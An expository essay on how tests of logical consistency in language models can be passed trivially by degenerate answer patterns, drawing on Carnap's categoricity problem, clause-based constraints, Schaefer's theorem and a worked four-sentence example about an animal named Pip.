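# Non-triviality requirements for tests of logical consistency in models

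## What a test of logical consistency checks

A test of logical consistency checks whether a language model (a program that answers in text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) gives answers to several related questions that fit together. A non-triviality requirement is an extra condition that stops a model from passing by a trick unrelated to consistency, the simplest of which is answering "yes" to everything.

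*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), cites two examples of logical inconsistency. A question-answering model called Macaw answered "yes" to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?", but "no" to "Does a magpie have wings?". A version of Meta's Llama 2 answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. A test can easily catch the missing "yes" about the magpie but overlook the extra "true" about the albatross.

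### Valuations and valid arguments

A valuation is an assignment of true or false to every sentence of a language. A language with only two sentences, "It is raining" and "The street is wet", has four valuations: both true, both false, and the two mixed cases. The definition sets no further limit, so if the language also contains "It is not raining", an assignment that makes both this sentence and "It is raining" true is still a valuation. A model's yes/no verdicts form a partial valuation, since no test covers every sentence.

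An argument is valid when its conclusion cannot be false while all its premises are true. "Every train to Leeds stops at York; this is a train to Leeds; so this train stops at York" is valid even if some Leeds trains skip York, because validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion.

A set of verdicts respects consequence if it never accepts all the premises of a valid argument while failing to accept the conclusion. If a passenger agrees with both statements about the trains but denies that this one stops at York, her verdicts do not respect consequence. If she doubts the first statement, her verdicts on this argument respect consequence whatever she thinks about York.

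Published tests often use a standard slightly looser than validity. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule that if a golden retriever is a dog, then a golden retriever is a mammal. This inference relies on a premise that the rule leaves out, "Every dog is a mammal". Another rule in the same test supplies that premise, which makes the argument strictly valid. A constraint is any rule that a set of verdicts must obey, whether it is based on logic or on facts about the world.

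### Verdict tests and reasoning tests

Cheng and colleagues divide the field in two. One part is "logical question answering". For example, a model is told that metals conduct electricity, insulators do not, anything made of iron is metal, and nails are made of iron. It must then say whether the statement "Nails cannot conduct electricity" is true, false or unknown. The correct answer is "false". In this kind of reasoning test, the model has to work out what follows from some statements, or whether they are consistent, and the tester compares its reply with a correct answer.

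Their other heading, "logical consistency", covers cases like the magpie. The tester needs no answer key, because the three answers cannot all be true, whatever magpies are like. A verdict test works this way, checking a model's answers only against one another.

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, built a verdict test whose scoring method several later projects adopted. They asked the model Macaw true-or-false questions about animals and plants and collected 2,612 constraints, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". The score is the share of constraints, among those whose condition the model accepts, where the model's answers also agree with the conclusion. A constraint about dogs is therefore not counted if the model denies that X is a dog. The dataset also contains 12,525 facts labelled true or false, which they use to measure accuracy separately.

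A test with "consistency" in its title may be a reasoning test that also requires correct answers. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. One family starts with "Is it true that cats are mammals?" and includes versions with two and three negations. A family counts as consistent only if all five answers match the correct labels, so a model that answered every version as if cats were reptiles would fail the family without contradicting itself. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model that they ran in April 2026, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent by this measure on only 60.3% of the families.

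Some tests mix the two kinds. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, gave models 390 "case files", each a set of premises with a bundle of questions to answer "entailed", "contradicted" or "unknown". They marked each answer against a label. They also used a solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, to check whether the answers in each bundle were consistent with one another and with the premises. Their repair method raised the share of bundles that passed this second check from 0.56 to 0.94. In their scheme an "unknown" commits the model to nothing, so a model could improve on the second check without any better logic, just by answering "unknown" more often. Salla and colleagues checked for this and found that the proportion of "unknown" answers stayed between 17% and 19%.

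### Testing where nobody knows the answer

Reasoning tests need an answer key, and many of the questions people most want to ask a model don't have one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts from this problem. One of its examples is a forecast that Argentina has a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. Nobody could grade that forecast three years before the tournament. But a forecaster who gives it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second forecast is only 30%, at least one of the two is wrong.

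They applied the same idea to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human, so no human can grade its judgement of a single position. But any beginner can see that in a position without pawns or castling, turning the board around does not change who is winning. In some of these positions, turning the board changed the program's estimate of the winning chances by as much as 69%. In a third experiment, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, to decide on bail. It was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

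In all three cases, the tester finds questions whose true answers must stand in some relation, even though the answers themselves are unknown, and checks whether the model's answers stand in that relation. If they do not, at least one of them is wrong, though the test cannot show which. Fluri and colleagues point out that a single counterexample is enough to establish inconsistency, while proving that a model is consistent is hard for most properties. They therefore chose checks for which every violation would be a real error, and accepted that they might find fewer errors that way. It is much less clear whether passing such a test shows that a model is consistent.

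### Coherence, accuracy and paraphrase

Verdicts are coherent if they could all be true at once, whether or not they are true. Someone who wakes up on a Wednesday convinced that it is Tuesday will expect tomorrow to be Wednesday and the weekend to be four days away. These beliefs are consistent with each other even though they are all false. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the more extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150% and is still perfectly coherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) likewise calls coherence necessary but not sufficient for knowledge.

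Accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, because true answers never contradict one another. *BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022) uses a made-up example to show that high accuracy is not enough. A model answers ten questions, then answers them again with the two texts in each question swapped, which should make no difference. It gets eight right each time, but its two mistakes fall on different questions in the two rounds. It is therefore 80% accurate in both rounds but contradicts itself on 40% of the questions.

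In practice, models with more coherent forecasts also tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns, then ranked the models by coherence and by accuracy. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. A coherence score is therefore evidence of accuracy for models that answer in the ordinary way, but it is poor evidence for a model that answers by some fixed rule, because the study included no such model.

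Jang and colleagues call giving the same answer to paraphrases semantic consistency, and they distinguish it from logical consistency. Kassner and colleagues make the same distinction. A system that believes eagles are birds should give the same answer to "Are eagles birds?" and "Is an eagle a type of bird?", and it should also get the implications right, for instance that eagles lay eggs. A model can do the first and fail at the second. Gu and Chen's results suggest that the gap can be large. GPT-5.4-mini got both versions right in 98.7% of families when they only put a question into the passive voice, but in 72.4% when they turned a conditional around, so that "if it is raining, the ground is wet" became "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

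### What it would mean to certify coherence

A verdict test certifies that a model is coherent only if every model that passes is coherent. It is not enough that every coherent model passes, because that is also true of a test that every model passes, and passing such a test proves nothing about coherence.

The first claim is fairly easy to secure, since the tester need only choose constraints that hold in every possible case. The second is harder. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) shows that both hold when a model states probabilities for a finite list of events. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti gives a check that the model passes if and only if some probability distribution fits all its stated probabilities. Once the model has passed, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent. Andrews contrasts this with the benchmarks in the literature, which examine only selected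 properties and so can miss other failures.

Even a check this strong covers only the questions the tester asked, so passing it shows only that those particular answers are coherent. Andrews and Sarkar, who use the same theorem, note that adding events to the list can raise the measured incoherence but never lower it.

### An animal named Pip

A very small test is enough to show how the second claim can fail. It contains four sentences:

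- (a) Pip is a bird.
- (b) Pip is a fish.
- (c) Pip is an animal.
- (d) Pip is not a bird.

The test has two constraints in the style of Kassner and colleagues. A model that accepts (a) must also accept (c), and so must a model that accepts (b). Both constraints are valid, and they catch some inconsistencies. A model that says Pip is a bird but denies that Pip is an animal fails the test, just as Macaw would have failed for its answers about the magpie.

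The all-true model, which answers "true" to every sentence, gets a perfect score on this test. It is a degenerate model, meaning one whose answers follow a fixed rule that ignores what the sentences say about the world. It accepts (a) and (c), which satisfies the first constraint, and (b) and (c), which satisfies the second. But it also accepts both (a), that Pip is a bird, and (d), that Pip is not a bird. This is the albatross error, and neither constraint rules it out. Such a pass is trivial because the model satisfies each constraint by accepting everything, including the conclusion.

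Like the all-true model, other models can pass the test with impossible answers. Four sentences allow sixteen patterns of answers, and ten of them satisfy both constraints. In five of those ten, the model gives (a) and (d) the same answer, which cannot be right for any animal. In one more, it says Pip is both a bird and a fish. The remaining four describe a possible Pip. Richardson and colleagues warn more generally that some constraints are easy to satisfy by chance, and that implications are easier than exclusions.

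Adding more constraints of the same sort would not catch the all-true model. It would satisfy a thousand rules like "if X is a bird, X has wings", because an "if this, then that" rule with a positive conclusion catches only models that fail to label some statement true. The same problem arises in classical logic, as the logician Rudolf Carnap showed in 1943 with a result that *Carnap's (Categoricity) Problem* (2025) revisits. Kassner and colleagues also included 776 constraints with negative conclusions, such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish", but the test for Pip has none. Its two rules need an addition that prevents any model from passing while accepting both that Pip is a bird and that Pip is not.

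## Why calling everything true breaks no rule of consequence

Carnap published his result in *Formalization of Logic* (1943), a book about whether rules of inference settle the meanings of the logical words "not", "and", "or" and "if". Brîncuş, in *Non-categoricitatea logicii (I). Problema unei formalizări complete*, recounts that in 1934 Carnap thought they did. He let logicians choose any rules they liked and held that the choice would fix what the symbols meant. He later accepted definitions by truth table as well, and he wanted the two methods to agree. The rules of a logic should prove every logical truth and license every valid argument, but they should also rule out interpretations in which the logical words lose their ordinary meanings. The usual rules of classical logic prove and license everything they should, but they also allow many such interpretations.

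The truth tables give the ordinary meanings of the connectives. For any sentences p and q, "not-p" is true exactly when p is false, "p and q" is true exactly when both are true, "p or q" is false only when both are false, and "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. A valuation that follows these tables is normal. Carnap looked for non-normal valuations that the rules of inference still permit, and found two kinds.

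### The two kinds of non-normal valuation

A consequence relation specifies exactly which conclusions follow from which premises. In *Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem*, Bonnay and Westerståhl (2016) call a valuation consistent with a consequence relation if, whenever a conclusion follows from some premises, the valuation never makes all the premises true and the conclusion false.

The all-true valuation meets the condition because a violation requires a false conclusion, and this valuation makes no sentence false. It would respect a bad argument too, such as "Pip is a bird, so Pip is a teapot", if someone added it to the record.

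Knowing exactly which sentences are theorems doesn't exclude the all-true valuation either. A sentence is a theorem of classical logic exactly when every normal valuation makes it true. In *A Note on Carnap's Result and the Connectives*, Haze (2018) considers adding the all-true valuation to the normal ones. The theorems stay the same, because the added valuation makes all of them true and every other sentence is still false on some normal valuation. The valid arguments also stay the same.

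The all-true valuation follows the truth tables for "and", "or" and "if, then", since those tables make "p and q", "p or q" and "if p, then q" true whenever p and q are both true. It departs only from the table for "not", because it makes both p and not-p true.

Carnap's other kind of non-normal valuation makes at least one sentence false. A tautology is a sentence that comes out true on every line of its truth table, and the standard example makes all tautologies true and every other sentence false. This valuation respects consequence because only tautologies follow from tautologies. If p is "Pip is a bird", neither p nor not-p is a tautology, so both are false. But "Pip is a bird or Pip is not a bird" is a tautology, so it is true. The valuation therefore breaks the truth table for "not", since a sentence and its negation are both false, and the table for "or", since a true "or" sentence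 has two false halves.

Suppose a detective has established only that the butler or the gardener did it, and we count whatever follows from her evidence as true and everything else as false. This again breaks no rule of consequence, and again an "or" sentence is true while both its halves are false. Whether the detective has made a mistake depends on what "false" means. If it means only that she does not accept the sentence, her reasoning is faultless. If it means that she denies the sentence, she contradicts her own finding, because she denies both that the butler did it and that the gardener did it. A language model's "no" can likewise be a denial or only a failure to affirm the sentence.

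Brîncuş gives Carnap's classification, which has only two kinds of non-normal valuation. In the first, some sentence and its negation are both true, so every sentence is true. In the second, some sentence and its negation are both false, but the sentence joining them with "or" is true.

Any valuation that respects consequence gives "and" its ordinary truth table, because p and q together entail "p and q", which in turn entails each of them. The same is not true of "or". Each of p and q entails "p or q", so "p or q" is true whenever either of them is. But "p or q" entails neither p nor q, so a valuation can make it true while making both of them false. According to Bonnay and Westerståhl, Carnap found this asymmetry alarming. He traced it to ordinary proof rules, which can express only that one sentence follows from others or that a sentence is a theorem. They cannot express that two sentences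 are not both true, which would exclude the valuation that makes every sentence true, or that two sentences are not both false, which would exclude the valuation that makes only tautologies true.

### From closed sets to truth tables

Both kinds are instances of a general fact. A valuation respects classical consequence exactly when the set of sentences it makes true is closed under deduction, meaning that the set contains everything that follows from its members.

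The proof is short. Suppose first that the valuation respects consequence and that some sentence follows from members of the collection. Those members are all true, so the sentence is true too, and therefore belongs to the collection. For the other direction, suppose the collection is closed, and take any valid argument whose premises are all true. The premises belong to the collection. By closure the conclusion belongs to it as well, so it is true. (Tautologies follow from no premises at all, so every closed collection contains them. An all-false valuation therefore does not respect classical consequence.)

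In *Carnap's Problem*, Koslow (2010) starts from closed collections instead of truth tables. He defines a valuation as a division of the sentences into two groups, true and false, in which the true group is closed. He proves that a conclusion follows from some premises exactly when every such division that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true. For one half of the proof, he takes a conclusion that does not follow, puts everything that does follow from the premises into the true group, and puts the rest into the false group. This division is a counterexample because the true group is closed, contains the premises and omits the conclusion. He never mentions "not" or "or" in the proof, which makes it less surprising that consequence alone fails to fix their truth tables.

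Closure under logical consequence is not enough to recover the truth tables, because it allows a model to accept every sentence. The set of all sentences is closed, since any sentence deduced from it is already in it.

If the model must also reject at least one sentence, no matter which, then the sentences it accepts must be consistent, meaning that they never include both p and not-p. The proof relies on explosion, the classical principle that everything follows from a contradiction. For any q, p entails "p or q", which together with not-p entails q. A closed collection that contained both p and not-p would therefore contain every sentence, including the one the model rejected. So rejecting a single sentence, even "Pip is a teapot", rules out contradictions on any subject. Logicians call a closed and consistent collection a consistent theory. The tautologies form one, and so do the consequences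 of the detective's evidence.

Suppose finally that the model must also accept, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. The result is an ordinary truth-table valuation. The model accepts exactly one of p and not-p, because consistency forbids accepting both and the new requirement forbids accepting neither. For "or", suppose the model accepted "p or q" without accepting either p or q on its own. It would have to accept not-p and not-q, from which "not (p or q)" follows, and that contradicts "p or q". The table for "and" already follows from the rules of consequence, and the table for "if p, then q" follows from those for "not" and "or", since it is equivalent to "not-p or q".

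The new requirement is useless without the earlier one, because the all-true model accepts each sentence or its negation by accepting both. Haze combines the two requirements by applying them only to simple sentences, the ones without logical words. For each of these, the model must accept either the sentence or its negation, but not both. Classical rules then extend this to every sentence, however complicated.

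The full requirement is usually too strong for a test of coherence. A model with no idea whether Pip is a bird should be free to accept neither "Pip is a bird" nor "Pip is not a bird". Its verdicts may still be coherent, because every consistent theory is part of at least one truth-table valuation, so the sentences the model accepts could all be true at once. Requiring a consistent theory is therefore enough if "no" means "I don't accept that". But if "no" means "that is false", a model that answers "no" to both sentences contradicts itself, and the test needs the full requirement.

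### Bonnay and Westerståhl's two principles

Closure and its additions are conditions on a finished set of verdicts, whereas Bonnay and Westerståhl approach the problem through language learning. They imagine a learner whose only evidence about "not" and "or" is which inferences other speakers accept. By Carnap's result, this evidence is insufficient. But the learner may also know some facts that hold of any language, and two of these are enough for the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if".

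One principle is non-triviality, which holds that the language contains at least one false sentence. They think this principle is "hardly in need of motivation". The other is compositionality, which holds that the value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts and how they are combined. If the only values are true and false, compositionality means that each logical word has a truth table, though not necessarily the usual one.

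Their theorem is that every compositional valuation that respects classical consequence is normal, except the one that makes every sentence true. To see how the proof works for "or", suppose that p and q are both false. By compositionality, the value of "p or q" depends only on the values of p and q, so "p or q" must have the same value as "p or p". But "p or p" entails p, and p is false, so a valuation that respects consequence must make "p or p" false. Hence "p or q" is also false, as the usual truth table requires.

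The tautologies-only valuation also fails compositionality for "not". It makes both "Pip is a bird" and "Pip is a bird and Pip is not a bird" false. The negation of the first is also false, but the negation of the second is a tautology and therefore true. No truth table for "not" can fit this valuation, because it would have to map false to both false and true.

The all-true valuation is compositional, since under it every logical word forms a true sentence from true parts. This agrees with the usual truth tables for words such as "and", "or" and "if", which give "true" when all parts are true, but not with the tables for "not" and "not both". Compositionality does not rule out the all-true valuation, so the theorem needs non-triviality as a separate assumption. Bonnay and Westerståhl point out that Carnap's book already contains essentially this proof. Carnap noted which of his valuations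 were compositional but did not pursue the point.

Compositionality would be a poor requirement on a model's verdicts because it would penalise reasonable uncertainty. The detective, who is uncertain, accepts "the butler or the gardener did it" without accepting "the butler or the butler did it", although she accepts neither part of either sentence. A compositional valuation would have to treat the two sentences alike, because their parts receive the same verdicts. A non-triviality requirement would not penalise her uncertainty.

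### Changing the rules instead

Other logicians, including Carnap himself, have tried to exclude the unwanted valuations by strengthening the rules of inference. Carnap allowed arguments to have several conclusions, and counted such an argument as valid if at least one conclusion is true whenever all the premises are. Brîncuş sets out the two rules that Carnap added for "not" and "or". One leads from "p or q" to the pair of conclusions p, q, so at least one of p and q must be true if "p or q" is. The other leads from the set of all sentences of the language to an empty set of conclusions. Since an empty set has no true member, this argument is valid only if every valuation makes at least one sentence false.

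The logician Alonzo Church, reviewing the book in 1944, called these additions "a concealed use of semantics". Carnap wanted rules that fix the meaning of "or" without presupposing it, but a list of several conclusions is hard to explain without saying that this one is true, or that one, or the next. Church recommended using semantic assumptions openly, and Bonnay and Westerståhl present their two principles as the first attempt to do so. Koslow also sides with Church and sees nothing in classical logic that needs fixing. He calls the all-true valuation something of a "cheap shot", though he adds that simply banning it would look arbitrary. His own definition of a valuation does exclude it, because both the true group and the false group must have members.

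Timothy Smiley and Ian Rumfitt proposed rules for rejecting sentences alongside the usual rules for accepting them. One such rule leads from accepting p to rejecting not-p. If rejection is correct only for false sentences, the all-true valuation breaks this rule, because it makes not-p true as well. Bonnay and Westerståhl reply that pairing acceptance with rejection may presuppose a grasp of negation, which the rules were supposed to supply. Murzi and Topey (2021), in *Categoricity by convention*, add that it is not obvious that people reason with rules of either enriched form.

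In 2013, James Garson proposed keeping arguments in their familiar form but placing a stronger requirement on the rules that lead from one argument to another. A valuation satisfies an argument unless it makes the premises true and the conclusion false. One might then require that any valuation that satisfies the arguments a rule starts from also satisfy the argument it ends with. The tautologies-only valuation fails this requirement for reasoning by cases, the rule that if r follows from p, and r also follows from q, then r follows from "p or q". Suppose p and r are both "Pip is a bird", and q is "Pip is not a bird". The valuation satisfies "p, so p", and it satisfies "not-p, so p" because it makes not-p false. But it does not satisfy "p or not-p, so p", because it makes the premise true and the conclusion false.

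Garson proved that under this demand, known as local validity, the classical rules force the classical truth tables, provided that some sentence is false. The proviso is needed because the all-true valuation satisfies every argument and so meets the demand. Garson also found that a standard rule for "all" fails local validity. The rule says that a proof that an arbitrary object t is a city also establishes that everything is a city. But a valuation on which t names Vienna makes "t is a city" true and "everything is a city" false. He therefore preferred to require that rules preserve validity, meaning that if every valuation in a class satisfies the arguments a rule starts from, every valuation in the class must also satisfy the argument it ends with.

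This solves the problem about cities, but it gives the logical words the meanings they have in intuitionistic logic, where "p or not-p" is not a law. Murzi and Topey object that this is too revisionary for anyone who wants to explain classical logic. Bonnay and Westerståhl object that it asks too much of a learner, who would have to understand both which arguments are valid and how rules preserve validity.

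Murzi and Topey return to local validity and replace the name in the rule about cities with a variable. They also drop the assumption that some sentence is false. In their system, p and not-p together lead to a dead end, which they write with a symbol that works like a punctuation mark and is not a sentence. A dead end cannot be true, so no valuation can make both p and not-p true, which rules out the all-true valuation. Murzi and Topey find Bonnay and Westerståhl's two principles plausible but doubt that a philosopher who holds that habits of inference alone determine meaning can appeal to them.

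Another, more technical criticism of the compositional answer concerns sentences with "all" and "some". Bonnay and Westerståhl extend their result to these words by adding the principle that logical words treat all objects alike. Del Valle-Inclan (2024), in *Carnap's Problem, Definability and Compositionality*, argues that the extension fails. In slides for a talk on the paper, del Valle-Inclan describes a language whose only predicate is true of everything. This language can single out only the set of everything and the empty set, so nobody could tell from its true sentences whether "all" means all or merely some.

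Del Valle-Inclan's other objection is that the ordinary interpretation of "all" is not compositional when the only values are true and false. Let x be Vienna. Then "x is a city" and "x is identical to x" are both true, but "everything is a city" is false and "everything is identical to itself" is true. Requiring compositionality would therefore exclude the intended interpretation. Adding more values would restore compositionality, but the theorem about "not" and "or" covers only two values, and more values allow more deviant interpretations. He proposes instead that valid arguments should preserve truth however one reinterprets their non-logical words. If some reading makes "x is P" true of nothing, that guarantees a false sentence without a separate principle.

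In *What Is Carnap's Problem and How Can We Solve It?*, Murzi and Topey respond to the example of the single predicate. They argue that the valuation isn't deviant, because "all" and "some" sentences have the same truth values in that language, so the valuation fits the usual meaning of "all" as well as the unusual one. They blame the confusion on Bonnay and Westerståhl's definition, which builds a meaning for "all" into the valuation itself. This dispute doesn't affect the case of "not" and "or", where Del Valle-Inclan accepts the theorem.

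### From logic to testing

These logicians were asking where the meanings of logical words come from, and none of the works above discusses language models, but Carnap's result still applies to them. A verdict test built from valid arguments checks whether a model respects consequence on a limited list of sentences, so a model that respects consequence on every sentence will always pass. Church's charge does not apply to this kind of testing. A philosopher who wants to derive the meaning of "not" from rules has reason to avoid semantic assumptions, but a tester already knows what "not" means and wants to find out whether the model uses it that way.

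Adding the argument "p and not-p, so q" to a test, with something absurd for q, does not catch the all-true model's contradictions, because the model accepts q along with p and not-p. The model does fail a rule that forbids accepting both p and not-p, since that rule has no conclusion to accept. Apart from the few logicians who believe that some contradictions are true, everyone will agree that a coherent model satisfies this rule.

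The test for Pip shows how the two differ. Its sentences were (a) that Pip is a bird, (b) that Pip is a fish, (c) that Pip is an animal and (d) that Pip is not a bird, and its constraints required a model that accepts (a) or (b) to accept (c). Going through the sixteen possible patterns of answers gives these counts:

| Addition to the two constraints | Patterns that pass | Passing patterns that accept both (a) and (d) | All-true model |
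|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2 | Passes |
| A model that accepts (a) and (d) must accept (b) | 9 | 1 | Passes |
| A model must reject at least one sentence | 9 | 1 | Fails |
| Both of these additions | 8 | 0 | Fails |
| No model may accept both (a) and (d) | 8 | 0 | Fails |

Requiring a model to reject at least one sentence rules out the all-true model, but still allows a model that contradicts itself by accepting (a), (c) and (d) and rejecting only (b). The proof that a single rejection guarantees consistency used explosion, which the two original constraints do not include. Constraints with a single condition, in the style of Kassner and colleagues, never include it, because the contradiction takes two sentences. The argument from (a) and (d) to (b) is an instance of explosion. Adding it alone still allows the all-true model, but adding it and requiring one rejection has the same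 effect as forbidding a model from accepting both (a) and (d).

The wording of a negative constraint can determine whether a model that answers "true" to everything passes. "If Pip is a bird, Pip is not a fish" can mean that a model which accepts that Pip is a bird must answer "true" to "Pip is not a fish", and the all-true model does so. It can also mean that the model must answer "false" to "Pip is a fish", which the all-true model fails to do. The two versions give the same result for any model that treats "not" normally, but the tester cannot assume that a model does, so the test needs at least one item that requires the answer "false".

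Eight patterns remain when no model may accept both (a) and (d), and in three of them the model accepts neither. Those three are acceptable if "no" only withholds assent, but they are excluded if the test also requires every model to accept one of the two. Of the other five, four describe a possible Pip and one describes Pip as both a bird and a fish. No rule of logic excludes that one, because knowing that nothing is both requires some knowledge of animals.

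## Which constraints reject which degenerate models

The all-true model passes the constraint "if Pip is a bird, Pip is an animal" trivially, because it labels every conclusion true. The all-false model, which labels every sentence false, passes it vacuously, because it never labels anything a bird and so no rule about birds applies to it.

Vacuous passes are familiar to engineers who check chip designs by writing down a requirement and having a program check whether the design meets it in every state it can reach. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment", which a system meets if it never receives a request. They quote researchers at IBM in Haifa, who reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new design, and that these passes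 always point to a real problem.

Engineers usually call a pass vacuous if some part of the requirement makes no difference to the result, which covers more than this example. A system that constantly sends acknowledgments, which corresponds to the all-true model, would also pass vacuously because it meets the requirement whatever "request" means. Distinguishing the two cases is useful in tests of language models because different constraints rule them out.

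A single pass cannot show whether it is vacuous. A coherent model that accepts both "A sparrow is a bird" and "A sparrow is an animal" gives the same answers as the all-true model. If the tester replaces the sparrow with a teapot, the coherent model rejects both sentences, while the all-true model still accepts them. Chip engineers have software that looks for vacuous passes automatically. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished its work.

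### The clause rule

Writing constraints as clauses makes it easy to see which degenerate models they catch. *A Rendezvous of Logic, Complexity, and Algebra* (Chen, 2006) defines a clause as an "or" whose parts are variables or negated variables. In a verdict test, the variables are the sentences put to the model. A sentence counts as true if the model answers "true", and its negation counts as true if the model answers "false". "If (a), then (c)" becomes "not-(a) or (c)", which a model satisfies by rejecting (a) or accepting (c). "Not both (a) and (b)" becomes "not-(a) or not-(b)". Any constraint on true-or-false answers can be written as one or more clauses.

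The "not" in a clause refers to the model's answer rather than the wording of the sentence. Sentence (d) of the Pip test, "Pip is not a bird", therefore enters a clause as plain (d) and counts as unnegated.

The all-true model fails a test if and only if some clause contains only negated sentences. A clause is an "or" of its parts, so it is false only when all of them are false. The all-true model makes every unnegated sentence true, so it satisfies any clause that contains one. If a clause contains only negated sentences, all its parts are false and the model fails. By the same argument with true and false swapped, the all-false model fails a test if and only if some clause contains only unnegated sentences.

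| Constraint | Written as clauses | All-true model | All-false model |
|---|---|---|---|
| If p, then q | not-p or q | Passes | Passes |
| If p and q, then r | not-p or not-q or r | Passes | Passes |
| Not both p and q | not-p or not-q | Fails | Passes |
| At least one of p and q | p or q | Passes | Fails |
| Exactly one of p and q | (p or q) and (not-p or not-q) | Fails | Fails |

Computer scientists call rules of the first two kinds definite clauses. The textbook section *Horn Clauses*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, notes that making every sentence true satisfies any set of definite clauses, and that definite clauses cannot express a contradiction. Adding "not both" rules makes contradictions expressible and catches the all-true model. But the all-false model also passes every "not both" rule, so the test needs a rule that requires the model to accept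 something.

*An early sign of satisfiability* (Lozinskii, 2016) proves the same rule for programs that search for an assignment of true and false that satisfies every clause in a set. If no clause consists only of unnegated sentences, the program can stop searching, because assigning "false" to every sentence is a solution. Lozinskii found 13 problems of this kind in a 2014 competition for such programs. Nobody had noticed, and the organisers used the same problems again in 2015. Experts had chosen these problems to be hard, so it would not be surprising if people designing a consistency test missed a similar gap.

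### Schaefer's trivial cases

Both halves of the rule appear in a theorem about constraint problems that Thomas Schaefer proved in 1978. Suppose puzzles can contain only certain kinds of constraint, such as "if p, then q" and "not both p and q", but each kind can be applied to any sentences, any number of times. Schaefer showed how hard it can be to find out whether such puzzles have a solution.

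Schnider and Weber (2023), in *A Topological Version of Schaefer's Dichotomy Theorem*, list six conditions, any one of which ensures that a computer can quickly determine whether all the constraints can be satisfied together. One is that every permitted kind of constraint is 1-valid, meaning that setting every variable to true satisfies it. Another is that every kind is 0-valid, meaning that setting every variable to false satisfies it. The other four concern the form of the constraints, for instance that no clause has more than two literals. If the permitted kinds meet none of the six conditions, the problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every instance quickly.

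Allender, Bauland and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Satisfiability Problems*, call the 1-valid and 0-valid cases trivial because every puzzle has a solution, so a solver need not read it. This is a defect in a verdict test, because the all-true model passes every test whose constraints are all 1-valid, and the all-false model passes every test whose constraints are all 0-valid. "If p, then q" is both 1-valid and 0-valid, so both models pass a test made up only of such rules.

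In another version of the theorem, the puzzle-setter may fix some answers in advance. Schnider and Weber note that the first two conditions then no longer apply, leaving the other four. For example, if the setter fixes q as false, the rule "if p, then q" requires p to be false too, so answering "true" throughout is no longer a solution. A tester can fix an answer in the same way by including one sentence that is certainly false, such as "Pip is a prime number", and requiring the model to reject it.

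### Scoring the test for Pip

The test for Pip has four sentences: (a) Pip is a bird, (b) Pip is a fish, (c) Pip is an animal and (d) Pip is not a bird. So far, the test requires only that a model accept (c) if it accepts (a) or (b). The last two rules are that a model must not accept both (a) and (b), since nothing is both a bird and a fish, and that it must accept exactly one of (a) and (d).

Only four of the sixteen possible answer patterns satisfy all four rules. In these patterns, Pip is a bird, a fish, some other animal, or not an animal at all. These are the only patterns that could be true of Pip, so a model passes on these four sentences if and only if its answers are coherent.

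The table below scores four models. The third, the affirmative-true model, accepts every affirmative sentence and rejects every negated one, so it accepts (a), (b) and (c) and rejects (d). The fourth makes an ordinary mistake by classifying Pip, a sparrow, as a fish, so it accepts (b), (c) and (d) and rejects (a).

| Model | If (a), then (c) | If (b), then (c) | Not both (a) and (b) | Exactly one of (a) and (d) | Score |
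|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-true | Trivial pass | Trivial pass | Fail | Fail | 2 of 4 |
| All-false | Vacuous pass | Vacuous pass | Pass | Fail | 3 of 4 |
| Affirmative-true | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | 3 of 4 |
| Coherent but mistaken | Pass, since it rejects (a) | Pass | Pass | Pass | 4 of 4 |

The mistaken model's perfect score is correct, because the test measures coherence and the model's answers are consistent with each other. The scores of the other three depend heavily on how many rules of each kind the tester includes. If the tester added another 96 if-then rules, the all-true model would score 98 out of 100. A high percentage on a test dominated by if-then rules is therefore weak evidence of coherence, and which rules the model breaks matters more.

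The all-false model fails only the fourth rule, and that failure depends on treating "false" as a denial. If "false" only withholds assent, the rule should forbid accepting both (a) and (d) but allow marking both false. The model would then correctly pass all four rules, because its verdicts would be coherent.

### A degenerate model that logic cannot reject

The affirmative-true model fails only the rule about birds and fish. No rule of logic could replace that rule, because the model's answers would form an ordinary truth-table valuation if it followed the usual truth tables for more complicated sentences. It makes every simple sentence true and its negation false, so it would make "Pip is a bird and Pip is a fish" true and "Pip is a bird and Pip is not a bird" false.

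The affirmative-true model satisfies every purely logical constraint, including the ones that reject the all-true model. A purely logical constraint holds on every line of the truth table, and the model's answers match the line on which all the simple sentences are true. Adding "all", "some" and "is identical to" doesn't change this, because logic allows a world containing a single object that has every property and stands in every relation to itself. Every simple sentence is true of that world, so no logical rule can exclude the answers that describe it. Carnap's all-true valuation can be excluded, because no possible world makes a sentence and its negation both true.

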